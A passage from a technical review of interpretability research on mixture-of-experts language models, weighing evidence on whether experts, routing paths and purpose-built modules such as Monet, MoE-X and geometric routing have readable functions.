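Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts affect predictions in the way their labels imply. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had a language model write 20 sentences based only on the expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much they estimated each one pushed the model towards the target.

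In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. But OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token in each layer and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert will rank in the top eight unless its contribution to the target is negative. A top-eight rank therefore shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Ranking first is stronger evidence, since a selected expert would do so by chance about one time in eight.

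The control has a similar problem. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert unused 80% of the time. Choosing eight of 64 experts at random would leave a given expert unused 87.5% of the time, so these experts were active on unrelated sentences somewhat more often than chance would predict. This may be partly because, when a trigger word consisted of several tokens, Herbst and colleagues used the one with the highest routing weight. Still, the router consistently chose the expert on matching sentences, and the difference between the two kinds of sentence shows that the labels carry information about routing. The test doesn't establish that the model would predict the target less well without the expert, because Herbst and colleagues didn't remove any experts.

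### The same experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas such as mathematics, chemistry, humanities and law. For each area and layer, they averaged each expert's routing weights and listed the experts with the highest averages.

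The lists were almost the same for every area. The overlap score is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one expert on average and score about 0.07.

Wang and colleagues call the core of these lists a "standing committee". An expert in it must rank near the top in more than 80% of the areas, and no other candidate may beat it on both average rank and consistency. In the layers they describe in detail, committees had two to five members and received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has committees too, even though it has two shared experts meant to handle general work.

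They also report that larger pools of experts concentrate the weight more. Their measure here is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 when one gets everything. Most of the increase is simple arithmetic, however. If the same k of N experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is already very close to the values they measured:

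| Model | Experts active | 1 − k/N | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The coefficients confirm that nearly the same few experts receive almost all of the weight in every area, but they are not evidence that this pattern becomes stronger in a larger pool.

Committee membership also depends on how many experts are active. Wang and colleagues varied this number in OLMoE and checked what share of the original committee members remained. With six active experts instead of eight, 39% remained, and with four, 17% remained. With 12 or more, fewer than 30% remained. A permanent core would probably have been more stable.

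### Why the last token may inflate the overlap

By default, Wang and colleagues record the routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model always has to produce a letter next. If their prompts ended this way too, they were comparing the routing of the same token, at the same step of the task, across nine subjects.

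The router's arithmetic explains why this would matter. For two hidden states x and x′, the difference between an expert's two scores is

rᵢ · (x − x′)

If two hidden states are nearly identical, each expert's score is nearly the same for both, and the router will usually choose the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this pattern in five models. The router can also choose the same experts for very different hidden states, because the difference between them may be perpendicular to the router vectors and leave the scores unchanged.

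They also found that the experts a model uses on a prompt do not always predict the ones it uses while answering. In deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts, counted over the whole prompt and not just its last token. The two patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. But the initial similarity seems to depend on the model and the format. It weakened when they removed the formatting that marks the text as a chat, and they saw nothing comparable in a version of ERNIE-4.5. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about the three models in the committee study.

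Load balancing is another reason to suspect that the overlap is specific to the last token. If three experts in a layer took half of the weight on every token, balancing would clearly have failed, but their doing so only at the ends of questions would hardly affect the average. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that balancing works against the way the models naturally organise themselves. Measuring the overlap at every token of the same questions would help to decide between these explanations.

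Wang and colleagues do have some evidence from other tokens. Words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee members across subjects, while technical terms had no fixed experts. They infer that the committee handles reasoning and grammar and that the remaining experts supply subject knowledge. However, they counted a word only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three areas. A chemical symbol or an accounting term may rarely appear in three areas, so this rule would exclude most technical vocabulary however the router handled it. Wang and colleagues also cite supplementary results on general web text, which has no common ending.

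### Removing the committee

Wang and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by removing it from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one and rerunning MMLU.

| Layer without its committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

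The damage is severe, especially for a change to a single layer. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no control in which they removed other experts, either at random or matched for how often the model uses them. Without one, it isn't clear that the committee is special, because removing any experts that hold most of the routing weight could have a similar effect.

Rescaling the remaining weights may add to the damage. If the removed experts held 70% of the weight, every remaining weight more than triples. The next layer then receives a sum in which minor contributions have become major ones, which probably never happened in training.

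Without the committee in layer 26, the model did worse than chance. It was right on only 5% of the MMLU questions it answered, whereas guessing among the four options would get about 25% right. This looks more like a failure to produce answers in the expected form, or a strong bias towards certain letters, than a loss of knowledge. It fits the suspicion that, at the last token, these experts help turn what the model knows into an answer.

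### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) take the view in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that a sequence of experts might be specific even if a single expert handles many unrelated things. They recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that followed exactly the same path.

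Many groups made sense as a unit. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish for "fat" and the Chinese for "blood lipids". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed visibly different paths when it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. (The three uses also come from different kinds of text, so this comparison can't separate the colon's function from its surroundings.)

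Ye and colleagues trace this to the part of the hidden state that affects routing. A layer with 32 experts has 32 router vectors, so its routing scores can depend on at most 32 of the model's 2,880 dimensions. The researchers split each hidden state into the part that lies within those dimensions and the perpendicular remainder, which cannot affect the scores. Across six models, the first part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The remainder predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. So each layer's router seems to sort tokens by different properties, and a path combines several coarse sortings into a finer one.

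In the middle layers, the part that the router reads contained little information about language or the token's identity or position. That agrees with *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which found that four models use largely the same parameters for different languages in their middle layers. It would also explain why experts for particular languages or words are easier to find near the beginning and end of a model.

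Paths are so specific that some coherence is inevitable. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths for ten million tokens. Tokens that match at all nine steps must have much in common, even if a person can't interpret any single step. A comparison by Ye and colleagues supports this. They grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering method in each layer, using the whole hidden state, the part the router uses, or the remainder. In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable.

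In samples of ten tokens, groups based on the part of the state the router reads contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the remainder and 1.4 for groups based on the whole state. Routing therefore seems to bring together different words with related meanings, which is more informative than coherence alone. Ye and colleagues did not compare the paths with those from random routers, and they take the claim that individual experts are polysemantic from earlier work.

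Other studies have found similar patterns in paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes paths for punctuation, names, expressions of time and verbs of speech such as "said", and Antoine and colleagues could predict a token's part of speech accurately from its path. But much of the appeal of modules for interpreting a model is lost with paths, because there are so many more of them to label. A layer of 32 experts would need 32 labels, while the paths through nine such layers could need millions.

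### Where the findings really conflict

Many of these results could be true of the same expert. Suppose an expert makes a large contribution when a LaTeX bracket needs closing, which happens on one in a thousand of the tokens it receives, and makes small adjustments to the rest. Its top 40 snippets would all be about brackets, so the method of Herbst and colleagues would give it a narrow label with a high score. That label would fail on ordinary tokens, which is the kind of failure Lasy and colleagues found. Whether the expert belonged to a committee would depend only on what it did at the end of a quiz question. The tokens that needed closing brackets might well share a path, too.

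The studies conflict over whether a short label can describe an expert as a whole. Herbst and colleagues say that MoEs are "inherently interpretable at the expert level", though they acknowledge that experts are not entirely monosemantic. The evidence from Lasy and colleagues is stronger because they tested the labels on a fair sample of what the experts receive. The short labels are better understood as describing what an expert does when it matters most.

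Findings also conflict on whether experts specialise by subject. Near-identical experts for law and chemistry are hard to reconcile with the domain differences reported for OLMoE, one of the models in the committee study. Much of the conflict probably comes from where the measurements were taken. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared whole passages from a mathematics collection with general web text. They found that passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than passages from the same collection, and so tended to use less similar experts.

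But subject matter is only one influence on routing. They also ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three MoEs. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, and two solutions to different problems by the same model overlapped at least as much. So the way a solution was written affected routing about as much as the problem it solved.

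Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, say that the lack of established metrics makes it hard to judge whether experts specialise. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) proposes a Semantic Specialization Index based on features from sparse autoencoders. By this index, specialisation both rose and fell during training, and it didn't keep increasing as models improved. The paper suggests that there may be a best level of specialisation. If so, developers who train only for accuracy have no reason to make each expert specialise in a single meaning.

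An index based on the meaning of inputs could still miss what an expert does. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that are alike or tokens that need the same processing. The bracket expert is an example of the second, since it receives many kinds of tokens and promotes a narrow set of symbols. If many experts work like that, a list of the topics they respond to will look incoherent even where the operation is simple. But an expert that responds to C++ directives and spices may really carry out two unrelated operations. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare what an expert adds to the residual stream for each of its topics, which the scores for routing labels don't include.

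## Can modules be designed to have readable functions?

Herbst and colleagues label experts after training. A designer can instead try to make modules readable from the start, either by specifying each module's function or by giving the network a structure that should favour simple modules.

### Modules with names

A neural module network assembles its modules to suit each question, and each module is named for its job. For "All the dogs are black", the network counts the output of find[dogs], counts the output of filter[black] applied to find[dogs], and checks that the counts are equal. These steps explain the answer only if each module does the job it is named for. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't force the "find" module to find dogs.

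Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules perform the functions they are named for. Their main test used NLVR2, in which a network receives two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true of the photographs. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects each module should pick out. Each module assigns a probability to every candidate box. The researchers counted boxes with probabilities above 0.5 as chosen and scored the choices by F1. The candidate boxes don't always fit the objects, so the highest possible score is 0.89. All the modular networks received the correct arrangement of modules.

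| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules with a light learned counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Light counter, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Light counter, modules pre-trained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Light counter, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |

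The most accurate modular network was barely faithful. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, a network's "find" module misses a dog because it has taken over some of the filtering from another module, yet the network still answers correctly.

They trace much of the problem to the counter. The flexible counter receives the boxes' image features as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to select what to count, which leaves the earlier modules with little useful training. A counter that only adds probabilities can't make that selection, but it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The light counter doesn't use image features either, and it has fewer than 300 parameters, which it uses to discount overlapping boxes and low probabilities.

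The language encoder can also create a shortcut, because it mixes information between words. In "red car", the numbers for "car" may already include redness, so "find" can select red cars directly. Hiding the other words from the module prevents this. The other remedy was to pre-train "find" and "filter" on a different dataset that marks the correct boxes. With both remedies, faithfulness was still little more than half of the maximum.

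Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules that answer questions about passages of text, using a dataset called DROP. They measured faithfulness as an error, so lower is better. Training two of the modules to pick out the right numbers and dates reduced the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Adding a module that went straight from the passage to an answer raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the faithfulness error from 6.9 to 9.5.

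### Roles assigned during training

A newer approach gives experts roles through the training loss. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studied one such design, I²MoE, which combines several kinds of input, such as text and images. Each kind of input has an expert that is meant to use information found only in that input. A "redundancy" expert is meant to use information the inputs share, and a "synergy" expert is meant to use information that emerges only from combining them. To teach these roles, training replaces one input at a time with random noise. For example, the text expert's output should change when noise replaces the text but stay much the same when noise replaces the image.

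Kim and colleagues tested the roles on synthetic data where they knew which expert should matter. With two kinds of input there are four experts, so an even split would give each a weight of 25%. The correct expert's weight ranged from 16% to 31% and averaged 24%, so the role losses had not trained the router to favor the expert whose role fit the data.

They then penalized similarity between the experts' internal representations, which raised the correct expert's average weight to 35%. This is better than an even split, but most of the weight is still on the wrong experts.

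They also tested whether explanations of individual predictions were faithful. An attribution method ranked the input features by importance, and the researchers replaced the top 5% to 25% with average values. If the ranking is right, this should hurt the prediction much more than replacing random features. Keeping only the top features should, conversely, preserve the prediction better than keeping random ones. On a dataset of app screens, the advantages over random features were:

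| Training | Replacing the top features | Keeping only the top features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor separation | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Separation only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and separation | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone didn't help. The combination looks much better, but its results varied by more than 10 points across three runs. Kim and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength, choosing from 18 values by the first of these measures on validation data, while the networks without the penalty had no such tuning. The test concerns which input features matter, so a good score doesn't confirm that the experts play their roles.

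Other recent designs restrict what an expert can be. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) first predicts named concepts from the input, then selects an explicit formula and applies it to them. It proves that enough linear formulas can approximate any continuous function, though the number needed depends on the function. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) draws its experts from recognisable families of simple models, so a person can inspect or replace each one. These experts are readable as formulas, but a formula over predicted concepts is only as trustworthy as the predictions, the same difficulty Subramanian and colleagues found with "find".

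### Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative

The designs that leave experts unnamed compete with sparse autoencoders, the networks that Lasy and colleagues used to find features in hidden states. An autoencoder computes a long list of features f from a hidden state x, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalising active features, so each column of D becomes a direction that the autoencoder uses only occasionally. Ideally, each direction represents one concept.

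The rebuilt state never exactly matches the original. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original states in Google's Gemma 2 2B with rebuilt ones, and the model's average on eight benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 47.3% with one set of autoencoders and to 33.7% with another. Someone who only wants to read the model can avoid this loss by leaving the original states in place. But the loss shows that the features miss information the model uses, and it is the main reason to build readable units into the model instead.

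### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

Monet follows from the idea that an expert must handle several topics if there are more topics than experts. It has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would be impractical, so Monet builds each one from two halves. There are 512 bottom halves, which read the hidden state, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Expert (i, j) joins bottom half i to top half j:

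Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and b and c are learned constants. Since any bottom half can join any top half, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts.

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and each expert has 16 neurons. A complete expert therefore needs 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights. Storing all the experts separately would take 17.2 billion weights per layer, while 512 pairs of halves take only 33.6 million. In general, N experts need weights in proportion to √N, so quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the storage. (A second version, which did better on benchmarks, divides each expert's neurons into left and right groups instead.)

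The saving makes the experts depend on one another. Each half belongs to 512 experts, and all the experts with the same bottom half read the same 16 quantities. Their weights are also linked, because an expert's weight is the product of its halves' weights. If a router gives each half of experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) a weight of 0.5 in order to use the two equally, experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) also run, and all four get a weight of 0.25. Monet has several routers per layer, which reduces this problem.

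### Removing a subject from Monet

Park and colleagues tested the experts by removing all those assigned to a subject and rerunning MMLU. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. They ran similar tests on three other models, though the rule for choosing what to remove had to differ. The averages below are calculated from their results for 14 subjects and, for Gemma, exclude the loss caused by inserting the autoencoders.

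| Model | What they removed | Points lost on the subject | Points lost on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4B | Experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | Experts | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3B | Neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder features | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Monet is clearly the most selective. Removing the features from Gemma had almost no effect. The removal looks indiscriminate in Park and colleagues' figures because they include the loss from the autoencoders, about four points on average.

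But the removals from Monet didn't erase much knowledge. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and Monet started at only 25.3% in mathematics and 28.3% in computer science, so its accuracy in those subjects could barely fall. In business, its best subject, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 42.9%, which is about a fifth of its margin over guessing. The loss of 4.1 points in engineering amounts to six of 145 questions.

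The results were much stronger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | That language before | That language after | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
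| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

After losing its Python experts, the model completed one Python function with shell commands and another with something close to C. So it may have lost the ability to continue in Python more than the ability to solve the problem. This is still good evidence that the chosen experts matter for the language they were assigned to.

Park and colleagues also removed experts whose use rose with the toxicity of the text. They tested each toxic prompt with 25 attempts at a continuation. Removing 4.1% of experts cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% cut it to 56% and lowered benchmark scores by about one point. But one of the experts they present as toxic responds to words like "diseases" and "infections" in health advice, so removing such experts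 could also remove harmless knowledge.

These interventions test groups of thousands of experts. For single experts, Park and colleagues offer only examples and acknowledge that they have not measured readability quantitatively. Some examples are impressive, such as separate experts for the "Bay" in "Bay Area" and in "Bayesian". Others are less impressive. One expert they list under biology responds to text about endangered species, but also to "tortilla", "tortured souls" and "tortoiseshell" buttons, so it seems to detect the letters "tort".

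### MoE-X: one wide, sparse layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aim for readable neurons rather than readable experts. They start from the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one wide feed-forward layer. If expert j has weight ωⱼ, neuron activations zⱼ and output matrix Wⱼ, then

ω₁W₁z₁ + … + ω₈W₈z₈ = [W₁ … W₈] · [ω₁z₁, …, ω₈z₈]

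The right-hand side is one output matrix applied to one long list of neurons. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the list has 16,384 entries. If two experts run, at least 12,288 of those entries are zero. Superposition should be less necessary in such a wide, sparse layer.

The MoE-X design makes the layer even sparser. With GELU, an ordinary activation function, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were active. Switching to ReLU reduced this to about 313, and adding a router that chooses the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons reduced it to 166.

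The router estimates this number without running the experts. It treats each expert's input weights as draws from a bell curve, so the neurons' values before ReLU also follow a bell curve, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ take little compute to find for each token. The chance that a neuron is active is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If μ/σ is −1.5 for one expert and −0.5 for another, the router estimates about 137 active neurons in the first and 632 in the second, and ranks the first higher. The estimates closely tracked the true counts.

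Yang and colleagues measured readability in eight-layer models trained on transcripts of chess games. The moves in a game determine where every piece stands, so the correct board is known. It can be described by 768 facts, each stating whether one of 12 kinds of piece is on one of 64 squares. "Coverage" is the average F1 score of the best single neuron for each fact. "Reconstruction" measures how well the board can be rebuilt in new positions using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact.

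| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, like GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, bottom and top halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet did worse than the dense model, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the linked weights of its experts. The removal results involved school subjects rather than chess facts, so this doesn't contradict them, but Monet failed the closest thing to an outside test of its readability.

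Some of MoE-X's lead may come from width alone. The models matched in active parameters, but the dense one had only 4,096 neurons to search for each fact. In a preliminary study, Yang and colleagues report a coverage of 0.53 for a dense model with 8,192 neurons and 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder, both higher than MoE-X's 0.428. (They also report that MoE-X beat an autoencoder when total sizes were equal, and the training runs may have differed.)

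The special router contributed little. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the ordinary MoE raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the router added only another 0.011. Starting from a trained dense model mattered far more than the router did. MoE-X trained from scratch scored 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer.

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe each of 1,000 random neurons, then use the description to predict which passages activated it. The smaller MoE-X, with 180 million active parameters, matched a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. The larger one, with 555 million, did better, but the comparison is uneven because GPT-2 Small is a much smaller model. Most of the labels are modest, such as "currency symbols preceding numbers". Nobody tested whether the labels predict what happens when these neurons are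 removed or changed. Readable neurons also don't give an expert a single readable function, because each expert contains thousands of neurons.

### Experts that write in one direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, make each expert as simple as possible. An expert takes the dot product of the hidden state with one learned vector, passes it through a non-linear function, and multiplies a second learned vector by the result. Its output therefore depends on only one direction in the hidden state and always lies along one direction. Their models, trained on Wikipedia articles, have 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers and between 76 and 84 million parameters.

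The router reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and compares them with a vector for each expert by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak look up which words its output vector makes most likely. For one expert these include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and for another "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

They then intervened in several ways:

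- **Steering:** They shifted tokens' routing towards an expert's vector. With a time expert, the total probability of words about time rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on relevant prompts. Across 44 varied prompts the median increase was 321%, and it was positive on 98% of them. Other categories responded much less, with increases of 20% for military words and 3% for social ones.
- **Suppression:** They blocked the router from using one expert. This lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of place words by 23%. For numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover", it had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.
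- **Surgery:** They overwrote the place expert's output vector, which lowered the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

Steering is the weakest evidence, although it gives the largest numbers. An expert's label lists the words that its output vector promotes, and steering adds more of that vector to the residual stream, so those words should become more likely even if the model rarely uses the expert to promote them. Suppression and surgery are more informative because they change what the expert contributes when the router would normally choose it.

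However, the controls are easy to pass. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the router uses at most about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one would almost never have run anyway. A better control would block a different expert that the router had selected.

The labels don't depend on geometric routing either. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that steering also works with an ordinary linear router, where it raised one category by 293%. They argue that cosine routing has the advantage of letting people read an expert's speciality from its position. But the word lists come from the output vectors, which experts with a linear router also have.

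### Monosemantic by definition?

Ternovtsii and Bilak call their experts "monosemantic by construction", but their inspection doesn't support this in the usual sense of "monosemantic". They judged about 15% of the 8,192 experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. Another 8% turn one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% mostly handle very common tokens and debris.

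An expert that writes along a single direction is not necessarily monosemantic, because that direction may not correspond to a concept a person would recognise. Each neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer also reads along one direction and writes along one direction, yet neurons in dense networks are hard to interpret, which superposition is used to explain.

Meaning can also depend on which features are active together. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about building on Monet and similar designs, gives the example of two features that mean "dog" when only the first is active, "cat" when only the second is, and "bird" when both are. Someone who examined one feature at a time would miss the "bird" meaning. The post's author, whose models run up to 12 experts per layer for each token, proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together in ways that their individual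 behaviour doesn't predict. This would detect some meanings carried by combinations, but experts can also be active together simply because they represent related concepts. The author presents readability as a goal that the experiments, all on models with fewer than a billion parameters, have not yet reached.

### What readable designs cost

The measured cost in performance is usually small. This table compares each design with the nearest ordinary one. For perplexity, lower is better.

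| Readable design | Measure | Ordinary | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named modules with both remedies | Accuracy on NLVR2 | 71.7 | 68.7 |
| Roles with separated experts | Micro-F1 on app screens | 52.7 (roles only) | 52.1 |
| Monet, 4.1B | Average of eight benchmarks | 52.0 (dense, 3.8B) | 51.1 |
| MoE-X, smaller | Perplexity on web text | 18.4 (ordinary MoE) | 19.4 |
| MoE-X, larger | Perplexity on web text | 15.4 (ordinary MoE) | 14.8 |
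| Geometric routing | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 32.8 (linear router) | 33.9 |

Unlike an ordinary MoE, Monet computes all its halves for every token and then sets most of the results to zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter version needs about 8% more computation than a dense model of similar size. A developer using Monet would therefore give up the efficiency of an ordinary MoE.

The largest of these models has 4.1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, far less than current language models. The small penalty and clean division of labour may not last at larger scales. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that in an ordinary MoE with 218 billion parameters, apparent modularity mostly disappeared in a causal test planned in advance.

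### Are readable modules more robust?

A module's label is most useful if it still holds on unfamiliar data. Nobody has reported writing labels for Monet, MoE-X or geometric routing on one kind of text and testing them on another. MoE-X predicted text from outside its training collection better than a dense model, but an ordinary MoE did about as well as MoE-X.

Some of the evidence from named modules is discouraging. The "find" module's average faithfulness was 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. The module's name described its behavior least accurately for unusual objects, where a user would most need to rely on it.

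Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether faithful networks generalise better. On NLVR2 they held out arrangements of modules that were longer, had several filters, or combined two particular kinds of module. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. This may be weak evidence about faithfulness in general, since even the most faithful network scored only 0.47.

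The result was very different on DROP, where the networks were trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Training the modules to produce the right intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. A plausible reason is that, when every training question asks for the longest touchdown, "find" can learn to return only that one. The network then fails when asked for the shortest touchdown, because "find" has already left it out. A "find" module that returns every touchdown works for both questions. The higher-scoring network also had extra training information, so faithfulness may not explain the whole gain.

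## What happens when routes are replaced or experts removed?

Researchers can test how much routes and experts matter by training a network with a different router, changing the routes in a trained network, or removing some of its experts. These tests can give different results. Suppose the correct output is +1 for one kind of token and −1 for another, and each of two experts can learn only a single number. If the router sends the first kind to expert A and the second to expert B, A learns +1, B learns −1, and the network makes no errors. Training with the opposite router works equally well, because A then learns −1 and B learns +1. But switching to the opposite router after training makes every output wrong by 2.

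Two routers can therefore work equally well for training even though the resulting experts are not interchangeable. If the router instead picks an expert at random every time, both experts learn the average, 0, and every output is wrong by 1. These experts are interchangeable, but the network would do just as well with only one of them.

### Training with arbitrary routes

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the learned router with a lookup table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert before training starts, regardless of context. They compared it with the Switch Transformer, whose learned router also picks one expert per token. The MoE networks had 64 experts in one layer and about 751 million parameters, and all networks were trained on Reddit discussions.

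| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense, similar computation) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| The token, assigned at random | 23.22 |
| The token, with similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| The token, with similar tokens spread out | 23.17 |
| The previous token | 24.16 |
| The position in the text | 25.07 |

Randomly assigning words to experts beat the learned router. The assignment stayed fixed, so each expert received the same words throughout training and could adapt to them. When a word's position determined its expert, each expert received a mixture of unrelated words, and the network did no better than a dense network.

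Assigning similar words to the same expert would probably produce the experts that are easiest to label, but it performed worse than assigning words at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar words benefit from separate experts because they need the finest distinctions. If they are right, the way of dividing words among experts that gives the best predictions can be one that no person would choose.

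The learned router sometimes outperformed the lookup table. With five MoE layers of 16 experts, it reached a lower perplexity (23.00 versus 23.21), and it also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens. But at 4.5 billion parameters, the table beat BASE, another learned method, throughout training. More recently, DeepSeek-V4 also used fixed assignment in its first three layers.

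Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, used a standard router but froze its parameters at their random initial values. They also tried redrawing them at every training step. Their models had four experts per layer, two of them active, and 295 million parameters in total.

| Router | Perplexity, multilingual Wikipedia | Perplexity, web text |
|---|---|---|
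| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Random and frozen | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| Random again at every step | 11.75 | 26.88 |
| None (dense, same active parameters) | 10.83 | 24.39 |

The frozen router did as well as the learned one, while constantly changing routes did worse than having no experts. These are single runs, but the second difference is far too large to be noise. Unlike a lookup table, a frozen router scores the token's hidden state, so earlier layers can learn to produce hidden states that it sends to a useful expert. Some of the learning may therefore move from the router to the rest of the network.

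*Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that picking an expert at random for each input worked as well as learned routing. However, the test used translation models with only two experts, and none clearly beat a dense transformer of the same size. The experts therefore provided little benefit that random routing could remove.

THOR is a network designed around random selection of experts. In training, it runs two random sets of experts on the same text and penalises differences between their outputs. THOR beat the Switch Transformer by about 2 BLEU points on average over 12 translation tasks. Because training rewards agreement, its experts should be close to interchangeable, so a separate label for each one would tell a reader very little.

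### Five routing schemes with nearly equal quality

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested whether more elaborate routing improves language models. They used small models like those in their steering work, with 1,024 simple experts in each layer, and trained them on 1.64 billion tokens, or about 14 passes through the data. In some routing schemes, the router selects experts for each token in several successive rounds within one layer.

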